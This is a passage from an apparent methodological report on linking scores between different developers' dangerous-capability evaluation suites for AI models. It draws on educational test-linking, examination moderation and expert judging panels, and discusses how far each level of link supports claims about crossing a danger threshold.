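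Then a developer releases two models that specialize in the skills that X tests. Both score 80 on X and 40 on Y. The mean on X rises to 56 and its standard deviation to 16.2, while the standard deviation on Y falls to 11.0. The threshold now matches about 86 on X.

| Reference group | X score matched to 60 on Y |
|---|---|
| The eight original models | 70 |
| With one specialist added | 79 |
| With both specialists added | 86 |
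| With both specialists added and model 8 removed | 94 |

A new model that scored 75 on X would be above the matched threshold in the first row and below it in all the others, even though the model and the original threshold are the same in every row. Matching ranks does not avoid the problem. With both specialists in the group, the third-highest score is 70 on X and 50 on Y.

The match depends on the kinds of models in the group as well as how many there are. If the analyst removed models 1 to 3 from the original eight, the match would stay at 70, because the remaining models have the same relative strengths on the two suites. The specialists change the match because their relative strengths are different. An analyst who has tested only similar models could therefore find the link very stable until a different kind of model appeared.

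### Why equal rank does not mean equal danger

Even a perfectly stable match would compare only the models' positions in each distribution. Suppose suite X tests whether a model can write convincing phishing emails, and suite Y tests whether it can take over an industrial control system. Statistical moderation would match the top model on X with the top model on Y, even though the first might deceive a few more employees than its rivals do and the second might be able to shut down a power station.

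Positions also don't show progress that all models share. If every model gained 20 points on both suites, all ranks and standardized scores would stay the same, even if half the models had crossed a danger threshold. A rule that applied to the top tenth of models would cover two out of 20, however many were dangerous. Adding 20 old models to the group would bring two more models under the rule, even though their capabilities hadn't changed.

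To connect ranks with danger, somebody has to decide which score on each suite indicates a dangerous capability. Suppose experts set that threshold at 40 on X and 90 on Y, and the top tenth begins at 35 on X and 92 on Y. A model at the start of the top tenth would then be below the threshold on X, while a model with the same rank on Y would be above it. Once the experts have set both thresholds, the auditor can compare each model with the threshold for its own suite and doesn't need to match ranks.

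### Testing how far the match moves

An auditor who still wants to report a matched score can show how much it depends on the choices behind it. The auditor should choose the main reference group and third test before seeing the results, because the developers will have an interest in the choice. Then the auditor varies three things:

- **The models.** Leave out one developer's models at a time, give each family of models equal weight, and add or remove older and specialized models.
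- **The third test.** Repeat the analysis with every anchor that a developer could reasonably propose, using both scaling to the anchor and a hypothetical population.
- **The date.** Estimate the link from the models of one quarter and check it on those of the next.

For the eight models and two specialists, the report would show that the threshold of 60 on Y matched scores from 70 to 94 on X, depending on the group. A score of 97 on X would be above the matched threshold in every version of the analysis, while a score of 80 would not support a conclusion. The report should also give the share of models that fall on the same side of both thresholds. Hanson and colleagues recommend calculating this share from test takers who were not used to estimate the link, because using the original group can overstate the agreement.

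A table's date matters even for tests that change slowly. An ACT mathematics score of 18 matched 440 on the SAT in Dorans's table and 500 in the 2018 table. Between the two, the College Board redesigned the SAT and the students changed, and the tables alone cannot show how much each contributed to the 60-point difference. ACT expects a new joint study with the College Board in 2027, when the current table will be nine years old. Since that table was made, ACT has shortened its own test and given students more time per question.

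A recent dispute shows what rivals are likely to attack in such a study. Classic Learning Initiatives (2023) published a concordance between its college entrance exam, the Classic Learning Test, and the SAT. College Board's *Higher Education Brief* (2024) objected that the sample of about 5,000 students was not representative, that students might have taken the two tests years apart, and that most SAT scores were self-reported. Among students whose scores colleges could check, more than 20 per cent had reported a different score from the one on record. College Board has a commercial interest, but staff of the Iowa Board of Regents and the state's public universities also concluded that nobody should use the tables.

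An AI developer could expect similar objections if it published a link to a competitor's suite using scores it had collected itself. The SAT and ACT organizations avoided many of these objections by running their study together and supplying official scores. The same brief states that their tables for subgroups of students matched the overall table, whereas Moses describes differences by sex and ethnicity in SAT–ACT links. People can disagree about how large a difference matters, so AI developers should agree on a limit before the analysis begins.

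Where matching changes results too much, the English experience suggests a more modest use for it. Burton and Linn propose that officials use an external exam to find schools whose grades look too high or too low, and then gather more evidence or have people inspect the pupils' work. An auditor could likewise treat a large gap between a model's positions on two suites as a reason to read the transcripts of its attempts.

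## Social moderation: matching results by expert judgement

In social moderation, the lowest of the five levels, people who have read enough work from two tests judge directly which performances are equally good. This requires no shared test takers and no correlation between the tests, so developers A and B could try it with the transcripts they already have.

An organizer first collects performances from both tests, across the whole range of scores. Judges grade a few shared examples together, compare their reasons and write down what each level of performance means. Each judge then decides alone which levels on one test correspond to which levels on the other. The organizer measures how far the judges disagree and settles the differences by discussion, a vote or asking a senior judge. This produces a table of corresponding levels based on the judges' agreement.

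### The decathlon's scoring tables

Mislevy uses the decathlon as an example, in which officials use a published table to turn results in ten events into points. At the 1932 Olympics, James Bausch of the United States beat Akilles Järvinen of Finland by 8,462 points to 8,292 under the 1912 table. Under the 1985 table, the same performances give Järvinen 6,879 points and Bausch 6,735, so Järvinen would have won.

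The 1985 table uses a formula for each event. Running 1,500 metres in t seconds earns 0.03768 × (480 − t)^1.85 points, and putting the shot d metres earns 51.39 × (d − 1.5)^1.05. Järvinen ran the 1,500 metres 30 seconds faster than Bausch, which is worth 171 points. Bausch put the shot 2.21 metres further, which is worth 135 points. Officials chose the constants, and no measurement can settle whether they set the right exchange rate between seconds and metres.

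Scores are comparable here because people have adopted a rule for comparing them. This works well in sport because the athletes know the scoring table in advance and it applies to all of them. Winning a decathlon means having the most points under the table in force. How dangerous a model is doesn't depend on a table, because a model that can shut down a power station can do so whatever score a table gives it. A regulator and several developers could adopt a table of corresponding scores, and an auditor could apply it without error, but this alone would be no evidence that the matched scores represent equal danger. The judges would need reasons related to harm for each match.

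### How England checked its examiners

English schools checked teachers' grades by judgement as well as by statistics. When Burton and Linn wrote their review, nine boards ran secondary-school examinations, and each school could choose its board. In moderation by inspection, an outside moderator regraded a sample of the scripts a teacher had graded, which could include projects and performances as well as exam papers. The guidance recommended choosing the sample at random or letting the moderator choose it. A teacher who chose the sample could mark those few scripts harshly, and the moderator might then raise the whole class's grades.

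One version of the procedure set limits on three kinds of disagreement. Suppose a teacher gives four pupils 40, 50, 60 and 70 marks.

| Check | Moderator's marks for the same four pupils | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 50, 53, 57, 60 | The moderator sees much smaller differences between the pupils |
| Standard | 30, 40, 50, 60 | The moderator is ten marks harsher throughout |
| Conformity | 70, 50, 60, 40 | The moderator ranks the pupils differently |

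If the marks failed any check, the scripts went to a second moderator, who decided whether to change the grades. The limits for these checks were partly arbitrary. They had to allow some disagreement, because nobody agrees perfectly, but very wide limits would detect no problems. A difference in standard is the easiest to correct, by adding or subtracting ten marks, but that adjustment can't settle which pupil is best.

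Comparing whole examinations was harder. In cross-moderation, examiners from each board judged scripts from the other boards, which had different syllabuses and types of paper. They either looked for the grade boundaries in a wide range of ungraded scripts (identification) or checked scripts that a board had already placed at a boundary (ratification). Ratification took less time, but attempts to express its verdicts of "lenient" or "severe" as numbers gave no clear results.

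Burton and Linn describe a 1983 study by Johnson and Cohen in which three examiners from each of three boards graded scripts from all three boards in physics, mathematics and French. Examiners from the same board differed from each other about as much as examiners from different boards did, which suggests that they could set aside their own board's standard. In physics and mathematics, Johnson and Cohen found differences between the boards' standards and could estimate how reliable those findings were. The French results were too inconsistent to support a conclusion, probably because judgements of language are more subjective, the boards weighted the parts of the exam differently, and some of the evidence, such as the oral test, was missing.

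A panel on dangerous AI capabilities would probably have more in common with the French study. Much of the work is open-ended, developers emphasize different skills, and they may withhold some of the evidence.

Earlier studies had found that examiners judged other boards' scripts harshly. Johnson and Cohen suspected that this was because the organizers had told examiners to apply their own board's standards. Marking scripts in full made grades only modestly more reliable than grading them on a first impression, and they doubted that it was worth the time. They recommended three-day sessions in which each examiner grades 40 to 50 scripts from each of four boards.

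In 1991 the examining council for England's vocational colleges combined statistics with expert judgement. It predicted each class's grades from an independently marked case study, the students' ages and their earlier results. About 8 per cent of classes fell outside the predicted range, and advisers visited them to find out why. The advisers attributed 59 per cent of these cases to grading standards and 26 per cent to unusually good or bad teaching programmes. The other 15 per cent were prediction errors or remained unexplained. Adjusting the grades without a visit could therefore have been a mistake in about two fifths of the flagged classes.

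Victoria, in Australia, used a related process called verification for work that counted towards its school-leaving certificate. Teachers graded their own students, and reviewers from outside the school checked samples of the work against common criteria. All schools also used the same tasks, so the reviewers had fewer differences to allow for than English examiners who compared different examinations.

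### Matching two tests or rating on one scale

Verification of common tasks resembles a stronger procedure that people often confuse with social moderation. In that procedure, judges rate every performance on one defined scale, whichever test it comes from, rather than matching the levels of two tests. They could use Anthropic's 0 to 4 scale for how much a model helps an expert. If the judges use the scale consistently and their ratings reflect a single construct, they act as a measuring instrument, and Mislevy counts the result as calibration.

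If judges rate work from two suites on one scale, the same models should get similar ratings on both, and data can show that they don't. Suppose that ten models take both A's and B's suites, and that judges give their work an average rating of 3 on A's suite and 1 on B's. Calibration has then failed, either because the judges are using the scale differently for the two suites or because the suites require different skills. If the judges had only declared that level 3 on A's suite counts as level 3 on B's, the same data would not contradict them, although it would be a good reason to ask them to reconsider.

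Some judges are harsher than others, so consistent use of a scale requires a correction for severity. A rater model makes it by adding one term to the item response formula. For a verdict of pass or fail,

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ − b − s)])

where s is the severity of the judge, and θ and b are the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty, as before. If the ability exceeds the difficulty by 0.5, a judge with a severity of 0 passes the attempt 62 per cent of the time, and a judge with a severity of 1 passes it 38 per cent of the time. For ratings from 0 to 4, analysts use a version with a separate step between each rating and the next.

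The correction comes from transcripts that both judges rate. Without them, a low score could come from either a harsh judge or a weak model. For example, two judges rate the same ten transcripts, and the first gives them an average of 2.6 while the second gives them 2.0, so the second judge is 0.6 points harsher. The first judge then gives A's model an average of 2.4 on other transcripts, and the second gives B's model 2.1. Adding 0.6 points to B's result makes it 2.7, which puts B's model ahead.

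Ten shared transcripts give only a rough correction, however. If the gap between the judges has a standard deviation of 0.8 across transcripts, the correction has a standard error of 0.25, almost as large as the 0.3-point difference between the two models. Forty shared transcripts would halve the standard error.

The correction also assumes that a judge is equally harsh on everything. A judge who works with exercises like B's every day may find them trivial and be harsh only on B's transcripts. An analyst can detect this if other judges see B's exercises differently, but not if the whole panel makes the same mistake. Consistency within a panel also doesn't guarantee that another panel would agree, as the Oregon and Arizona scores for the same essays showed.

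### Comparing performances in pairs

Many people find it easier to say which of two performances is better than to give either of them a number. In paired comparative judgement, each judge sees two performances at a time and picks the better one. The analyst then finds the positions on a scale that best explain all the choices:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ₁ − θ₂)])

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the quality of the two performances. A judge's general severity has no effect, because a judge who sees both performances as one unit worse still sees the same difference between them. Newton (2007), in *Comparability Monitoring*, a review of English practice, considered the method a genuine advance and reported that it had displaced identification and ratification. Judges tend to find the work tedious and slow. A panel that compared each of 40 transcripts with 20 others would have to make 400 choices.

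The method produces a reliability figure, which is the share of the variance in estimated quality that is not due to error. With 20 comparisons for each transcript, the error variance is at least 0.2. If the estimated positions have a standard deviation of 1.2, their variance is 1.44 and the reliability is at most 1 − 0.2/1.44, or 0.86.

Critics have two objections to taking such figures at face value. The first concerns adaptive versions, in which software saves time by pairing performances that seem similar so far. A transcript that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then mostly compared with other early winners. Later comparisons do little to correct the lucky start, so the scale looks more spread out, and more reliable, than it should. The organizer can avoid this by fixing the pairs in advance, or check for it by having a second group of judges repeat the exercise.

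Newton's own objection is more serious for linking. Judges who compare answers to different tasks must allow for how difficult each task was, and research suggests they do this imprecisely at best and with large systematic errors at worst. An exam that looks easy to a senior examiner may not have been easy for the students. Newton points out that judges can agree with each other, and each be consistent, without being accurate.

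Suppose that all the judges underestimate the difficulty of B's exercises by 0.5 units. According to the formula, they will then prefer A's transcript 62 per cent of the time when two models are equally good. A judge's general severity cancels out in a paired comparison, but a bias about one suite does not, so all of B's transcripts will be rated 0.5 units too low. The reliability figure could still be excellent despite this error.

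### Newton's challenge to the ranking of links

In 2010 Newton criticized American psychometricians for classifying links by how closely they resemble equating, which is hardly a useful ideal for the examinations that English examiners have to compare. Newton proposed starting from definitions of comparability instead. In *A guide to comparability terminology and methods*, a method is a technique for making a comparison, and a definition is the rationale and purpose behind the comparison. Most methods can be used with several definitions, but some combinations are invalid because the method does not address the definition.

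For developers A and B, equivalent results could mean that their models are "equally skilled at hacking" or "equally useful to a criminal gang". The same panel might match the suites differently under each definition. A model that finds obscure flaws but explains them badly would do better under the first. The organizer therefore has to choose a definition before the judges start and publish it with the result.

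In reply to Newton, Walker (2010) argued for *Linking Through Improved Design, Not Redefinition*. Both have a point here. The five levels are still a good guide to what the data can support, but they don't define what a panel should be matching. And a better definition would not make up for missing transcripts or for suites with very little in common.

### Joint tests and expert ratings in AI

Several AI evaluations from 2026 include parts of this procedure, but in each, the judges applied shared criteria to shared tasks, so they did not have to decide whether results from different suites reach the same danger level. Outside reviews of a single developer's decision, such as MCNAIR's review for Mythos 5.1, do not make that comparison either.

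The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, has run three joint tests. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, in which two AI models worked on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Staff at the institutes read the full record of each attempt, including the model's reasoning and tool use, and decided whether the model had behaved safely.

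Singapore's institute supplied detailed annotation guides, and colleagues in Australia, Japan and South Korea checked its English verdicts. Two further AI models also judged every attempt. After feedback on the previous round, the organizers put the models' verdicts on a separate sheet so they would not influence the human judges.

The larger AI judge disagreed with the human verdict in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 23 to 41 per cent. The AI judges were usually more lenient. Some passed a model that had started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, whereas people failed it for having started. A panel could use AI judges to sort transcripts, but with error rates like these it should not let them set a danger threshold.

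The human judges also sometimes disagreed about the same attempt. They could not always tell whether a task was harmful, for example when it involved sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In doubtful cases, some chose pass or fail while others chose "not applicable". Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on how to treat ambiguous tasks before the test begins. Their judges had the same tasks, the same guides and only a few categories, so a panel that compares different test suites should expect more disagreement.

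Such a panel would have to allow for large differences between tests, as the network's cybersecurity tests show. British, Australian and EU testers ran two models on two public sets of hacking exercises, Intercode and Cybench, and varied the prompts, tools and other settings. The choice of exercises affected the success rate most. One model solved over half of Intercode within 125,000 tokens (the units in which models process text), but its success rate on Cybench had barely reached 5 per cent at 150,000. Someone who saw only the two percentages might well think they came from very different models.

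Judges agree more closely when they have precise criteria. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, two annotators worked separately with criteria written for each case and agreed on 210 of 216 attempts. But such percentages include agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI models for undesirable behavior in conversation, reports that pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9 per cent of responses, with a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 54 per cent by chance. If both judges called 95 per cent of cases safe, chance agreement would be about 90 per cent, and even 97 per cent agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.7. A panel should therefore judge many transcripts near the danger threshold, where agreement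 is hardest.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) is a small but useful model of the procedure. Two people independently labelled 120 attempts on three questions. They then discussed their standards, judged one question again and settled the remaining disagreements together. The author released the labels from before the discussion, so readers can see how far the two agreed at first. However, the second annotator was the author's colleague, and a panel on danger thresholds would need more independence.

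Panels do not yet have their own official guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which covers comparability between evaluations. But according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance is for automated evaluations, in which people do not score individual items.

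### A panel for developers A and B

Suppose that an outside body wants to know which score on A's hacking suite corresponds to B's danger threshold. It could recruit eight judges who break into networks or defend them for a living and who have no ties to either developer. Before they see any results, they would agree on level descriptions that fit both suites, such as these:

| Level | What the model achieved |
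|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond what freely available scanning tools would find |
| 1 | Found a known weakness but could not exploit it |
| 2 | Broke into one machine through a known weakness |
| 3 | Moved through a network to its target, with some human help |
| 4 | Reached its target alone, despite active defenders |

The outside body would then draw 40 transcripts from each suite, covering the whole range of scores and including failures. It would remove the names of models and developers but leave in the tools, budgets and number of attempts, because the judges need them to assess how impressive a result is. After practising on shared examples, the judges would rate the transcripts without seeing one another's ratings or those of any AI judge. If three judges rated each of the 80 transcripts, each judge would have 30 to read, which would take about three days at 45 minutes per transcript.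 The assignments should overlap enough to estimate how severely each judge rates.

A score describes performance on a whole suite, so judges cannot place a threshold from single transcripts alone. They would also receive folders, each containing ten attempts by one model, with successes and failures in proportion to its score. Each judge would decide which of A's folders show at least as much capability as the folders from models at B's threshold. The judges would then discuss their largest disagreements and could revise their answers, but the outside body would publish the original answers too.

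Suppose the judges place the match at 58 per cent on A's suite, on average, with a standard deviation of eight points and so a standard error of 8/√8, or 2.8 points. A's model scored 62 per cent, so it would be above the matched threshold. A second panel of eight, working independently with the same instructions, then arrives at 67 per cent with a similar spread, which would put A's model below the threshold. The panels differ by nine points, with a standard error of four, so the difference is probably not just chance. If the outside body had convened only the first panel, it would have had no sign of the problem, because the eight judges agreed with one another fairly well.

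The outside body should then find out why the panels differ before it considers averaging their answers. One panel might regard a hint from a human as minor help while the other treats it as decisive. A clearer level description could fix that. If the panels disagree about which exercises are harder, the outside body could ask human hackers to attempt a sample from both suites, then give their times to a third panel. This would also address Newton's objection, since the judges would no longer have to guess how difficult the tasks were.

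The panels should do most of this before a new model arrives, because evaluators may have little time with it. SecureBio, for example, had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. Once the match exists, judges only need to check that the new model's transcripts fit the level matched to its score. The outside body should convene a new panel whenever a developer changes its suite, and perhaps every six months otherwise. Each new panel should re-rate some old transcripts without knowing they are old. If the ratings have fallen, the judges have probably become stricter, and a model with the same capability would look less dangerous than before.

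AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before 2025, set out a similar aim for a single evaluator, to define in advance which results count as above a capability threshold. Defining this in advance matters even more with two developers, because once the scores are out, both will know which match would suit them.

### Bias, secrecy and conflicts of interest

Judges who use AI models every day may recognize a model by its style even after names are removed from the transcript. The outside body can ask judges to guess the developer after each rating, then compare the ratings from correct guessers with the other ratings. It can also look for favouritism as Johnson and Cohen did, by checking whether judges with the same background agree with each other but not with the other judges. Neither check would reveal a bias that all the judges share. If every judge came from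 corporate network security, for example, the panel might underrate attacks on industrial equipment. The best available protection is to recruit the second panel from a different part of the field.

Secrecy is a harder problem, especially in biology, where a transcript that proves a dangerous capability may itself be dangerous. According to AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators be open about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material such as biological and cyber datasets. To work within this limit, panelists could read the transcripts at a government institute, and the outside body could publish the level descriptions, the ratings under code numbers and how much the panelists disagreed. Readers would still have to trust the panel about the transcripts, much as they would with the independent statements that the STREAM standard allows for sensitive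 details.

Conflicts of interest are likely because few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them work for AI companies or want to. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the field's independence. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose payment does not depend on their findings. The signatories also ask companies to use several evaluation organizations and to let them say publicly where their conclusions differ.

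These conditions would suit a panel well, but they do not cover how the evidence is chosen. A developer that picked its own transcripts could make its model look less capable without influencing the judges directly. The outside body should draw the transcripts at random from the complete records, for the same reason that English teachers were not supposed to choose which scripts the moderator saw.

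## What each level allows one to say about a danger threshold

An auditor can make different claims about the same pair of scores, depending on the level of the link. Suppose that developer A's model solves 62 per cent of A's hacking suite. The linking group averages 50 per cent on that suite, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so A's model is one standard deviation above the mean. On developer B's suite, the same group averages 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. B's danger threshold is 35 per cent, also one standard deviation above the mean. Nobody has run A's model on B's suite, and an official wants to know whether it would cross B's threshold. Real developers do not tie a threshold to one score, but doing so here makes the levels easier to compare.

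### One case at five levels

| Level | What the auditor may write | What remains open | Overstatement to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | "The model's score is equivalent to 35 per cent on B's suite, which is B's threshold." | Whether the model would reach 35 again on a second run | "The model's true ability is at or above the threshold." |
| Calibration | "On a common scale of hacking ability, the model is at 1.05, give or take 0.65, and B's threshold is at 1.13." | Which side of the threshold the model is on | "The model falls short of B's threshold." |
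| Projection | "Of models like those in the linking group that score 62 on A's suite, about 37 per cent would reach B's threshold." | Whether this model resembles the group | "The model would score 33 on B's suite, so it is below the threshold." |
| Statistical moderation | "The model is as far above these models' average on A's suite as B's threshold is on B's suite." | How the model would do on B's suite | "The model has reached B's threshold." |
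| Social moderation | "Six of eight judges considered the model's work on A's suite at least as serious as work at B's threshold." | Whether another panel would agree, and whether the judges are right | "The model is as dangerous as one at B's threshold." |

Equating would be possible only if A and B used two forms of one suite. Even then, it would support only a claim about a score. If both forms had a reliability of 0.9, only about 41 per cent of models that scored 62 on A's form would reach the equivalent score of 35 on B's, because a score well above the average usually includes some luck. The auditor could still apply B's rule to the converted score, because a model that scored exactly 35 on B's form would have had just as much luck, and B's rule would count it as having reached the threshold.

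For calibration, suppose that A's 50 exercises have a reliability of 0.9. Then 20 exercises of the same quality have a reliability of about 0.78, so scores on B's suite spread more widely. Measured in standard deviations of true ability, a score one standard deviation above the mean is 1.05 on A's suite and 1.13 on B's. The model is therefore slightly below the threshold, but the difference of 0.08 is much smaller than the margin of error.

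Projection and statistical moderation can give different answers from the same data. If the correlation between the suites is 0.8, projection gives A's model, which scored 62, a 37 per cent chance of reaching B's threshold of 35. Statistical moderation matches positions, which converts 62 to exactly 35 and puts the model at the threshold. It would give the same result at any correlation, even if the two suites were unrelated and A's model had only the 16 per cent chance of a model picked at random. At a correlation of 0.8, if an auditor took the matched score literally for 100 models that scored 62 on A's suite, about 63 of them would be false alarms.

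Either sentence has to include the group of models it is based on, because both links can change with the group. Saying "a 37 per cent chance" without specifying the group is an overstatement.

The judges compare the work itself, so their answer depends on which judges took part but not on the group's average. In the earlier example, one panel's match would put A's model above B's threshold and another panel's would put it below.

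### Which claims each level supports

An official may want to make claims other than the one about a threshold. The next table assumes that the auditor has met each level's requirements.

| Claim | Equating | Calibration | Projection | Statistical moderation | Social moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same converted score means the same capability | Yes, within the margin of error | On average, but one score may be less precise | No | No, only the same position in the group | No, only the same level in the judges' view |
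| Model 1 is more capable than model 2 | Yes, if the gap exceeds the error | Yes, if the gap exceeds the error of both tests and the link | Only as a probability | Only relative to the group on each suite | Only as a judgement |
| The model crosses another developer's threshold | Yes, on the converted score | Yes, if it is clear of the margin of error | Only as a probability | No | Only as a judgement |
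| A certain share of models is above the threshold | Yes | Yes, after a correction for measurement error | Yes, for models like the linking group | Only for the reference group itself | Only if judges place every model |
| Models are improving over time | Yes, while errors between successive forms stay small | Yes, with regular checks on new models | Only while the relationship between the suites holds | Only against a fixed group whose link still holds | Only if judges also re-rate old work |
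| Experts regard the results as equally serious | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Statistical moderation makes the share of models above the threshold the same on both suites for the reference group. If 16 per cent of the group scored above 35 on B's suite, the method matches ranks by picking the score on A's suite that 16 per cent of the group exceeded. In a new group, the shares above these two scores can differ.

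Trends are difficult to measure through a link because the link can go out of date just when people start to care about the scores. The National Research Council describes this happening in Kentucky and North Carolina, where students' scores improved somewhat more on the states' own tests than on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey with no consequences for schools. As teaching moved closer to the content of the state test, that test became easier for each new year of students. Anyone who used an old link to convert state scores to the NAEP scale would have overestimated students' progress on NAEP.

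Expert agreement is the only claim that social moderation, the lowest level, supports and the higher levels do not. B's experts set the threshold at 35 per cent after looking at B's tasks. Equating would convert that threshold to a score on A's form, but if they had set it too high, it would be too high on both.

### Why a link can work for groups and fail for one model

American studies that linked other tests to NAEP found that the links were much more accurate for large groups than for individual students. In Minnesota, according to the National Research Council, a link between NAEP and an international test of mathematics and science predicted the percentages of students who would score in the international top tenth and top half to within 2 to 5 per cent. McLaughlin's 1998 study of four states found that individual students' linked scores had a 95 per cent confidence interval of almost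 two standard deviations. In Iowa, Waltman compared the levels that students reached on NAEP and on the state's usual test. At least two thirds of the students at the advanced level reached different levels on the two tests.

Linn and Kiplinger found that a link could estimate a state's average on NAEP but was inaccurate for scores at the top and bottom of the scale. Advanced students, who score at the top, are the closest counterpart to models near a danger threshold.

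The projected score for A's model on B's suite is 33 per cent, with errors from both tests and from the link. The table below breaks down the uncertainty in units of the variance of B's scores, using the reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.78 from above and a linking group of 12 unrelated models.

| Source of error | Variance | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Luck on B's suite | 0.22 | More exercises in B's suite |
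| Skills that only B's suite tests | 0.07 | Suites with more similar content |
| Luck on A's suite | 0.07 | More exercises in A's suite |
| Uncertainty about the link | 0.06 | More models in the linking group |
| Total | 0.42 | |

A variance of 0.42 is a standard deviation of 0.65, or 6.5 points on B's suite. With so few models in the linking group, the 95 per cent range for A's model runs from about 18 to 48 per cent. The threshold of 35 per cent is near the middle of that range. A perfect link would remove only the smallest of the four errors.

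For a group of models, most of this error averages out. If 20 unrelated models all scored 62 on A's suite, the standard error of their predicted average on B's would be 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for one model. Adding more models could never bring it below 0.25, because every prediction shares the error in the estimated link.

Averaging does not remove bias either. *Coming to Terms* distinguishes the accuracy of a link, which improves with more test takers, from its consistency across kinds of test taker, which depends on the tests and on what the test takers have learned. If the link overestimates the score of each of A's models on B's suite by the same amount, it will overestimate their average by that amount too. A link can therefore be good enough to describe the industry as a whole but misleading for one developer.

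The National Research Council advises people who develop links to set accuracy targets based on the intended use. Its examples include a standard error below 0.05 standard deviations for comparing two districts' averages, and correct classification of at least 95 per cent of individual students. Suppose the official wants to be 95 per cent sure whether each model is above or below B's threshold. With projection at a correlation of 0.8, this is possible only for models that score below about 50 or above about 80 per cent on A's suite, even if the auditor knows the link perfectly. About half of the linking group would score between those figures, as A's model does.

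### Why success and failure count differently

Linking also doesn't correct for a lack of effort in the original results, however precise the link is. In another study that the National Research Council summarizes, 8,239 applicants to the US armed forces took both the military's entrance test and a NAEP mathematics survey. The link between the two was accurate to about 0.02 standard deviations. But the applicants knew that nothing depended on the survey, so they may not have tried hard, and the results may have underestimated what they could do.

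Dangerous capability tests have the same problem, and it affects low scores much more than high ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. A model may fail to break into a network because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited only 5 per cent of the vulnerabilities of one type in a cybersecurity benchmark. When researchers on Project Naptime gave it a better scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts.

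A model's failure on a test is still some evidence that it lacks the capability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse by particular attackers, if the testers are better than those attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Testers might manage this by using versions of the model that lack safeguards, as long as nobody steals those versions. For a model that might act on its own, testers would have to find everything the model itself could find, which is a much higher standard. Success on a test can also mislead, for example if the model saw the answers in training.

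A link complicates this asymmetry, because a lower bound on one suite does not become a lower bound on another when it is converted. Suppose A improves its tools and its model's score rises from 62 to 74 per cent, two standard deviations above the linking group's mean. That is good evidence that the model has more hacking ability than A had previously shown. The projection would now give an 84 per cent chance of crossing B's threshold, but this figure is unreliable, because the models in the linking group took A's suite with the old tools and might also have scored higher with the new ones. The auditor would have to retest the group with the new tools before using the link.

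### Two suites, two lower bounds

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this kind of testing mathematically. They put all dangers on one scale of severity and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous an AI model is. Tests for levels that the model has not reached always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If a suite has a constant detection rate of k per unit of severity, the probability that the estimate falls more than d units short is

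exp(−k × d)

and, for models well above the bottom of the scale, the average shortfall is close to 1/k.

In the first example, severity runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is 5, and models become one unit more dangerous per time step. Testers with a sensitive suite notice the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. Testers with a suite a quarter as sensitive never notice it in just under 10 per cent of cases, and take 1.5 steps on average in the rest.

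Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results. Suppose A's suite has a rate of 2, B's has a rate of 0.5, and each developer has a model with a true severity of 6.

| | A's suite | B's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of severity | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Chance of detecting that the model is above 5 | 86% | 39% |

The two models are equally dangerous, but A's model would get the higher estimate about 80 per cent of the time because B's test is weaker. Both estimates would be valid lower bounds, but an official who read them as measurements would then wrongly conclude that B's model was safer.

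An auditor who knew the detection rates could try to correct every estimate from B's suite by adding two units, the average shortfall. The estimates would then be about right on average, but each would exceed the model's true severity in 63 per cent of cases, so it would no longer be a lower bound on what the model can do. It is better to run both suites on the same model and take the higher result, which is still a lower bound. If the suites' chances of detection are independent, their rates add up to 2.5, and the higher result falls short by only 0.4 units on average.

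A test suite's sensitivity can also vary along the severity scale. Bova and colleagues let both detection rates drop to 0.1 above a severity of 6, as if the testers had run out of money for harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rose to about 10 per cent with the more sensitive suite and 40 per cent with the less sensitive one. When they moved the threshold above the point where the rates drop, that chance rose past 80 per cent with both. Two suites could therefore agree closely on every model tested so far and both be nearly useless at the threshold.

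These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues say that inferring detection rates from real evaluations is difficult and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They assume that there are no false alarms and that every test has a place on one scale of severity. For developers A and B, the second assumption already includes much of what a link is supposed to establish. A panel of judges would first have to decide which of A's tasks match which of B's in severity.

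### Whether to publish a weak link

Some people would publish a weak link and label it accurately, because readers will compare developers' results anyway. Without a link, readers would set A's 62 per cent beside B's threshold of 35 and conclude that A's model was far above the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart also note that test results give policymakers shared reference points for deciding when to act, though the results cannot guarantee safety.

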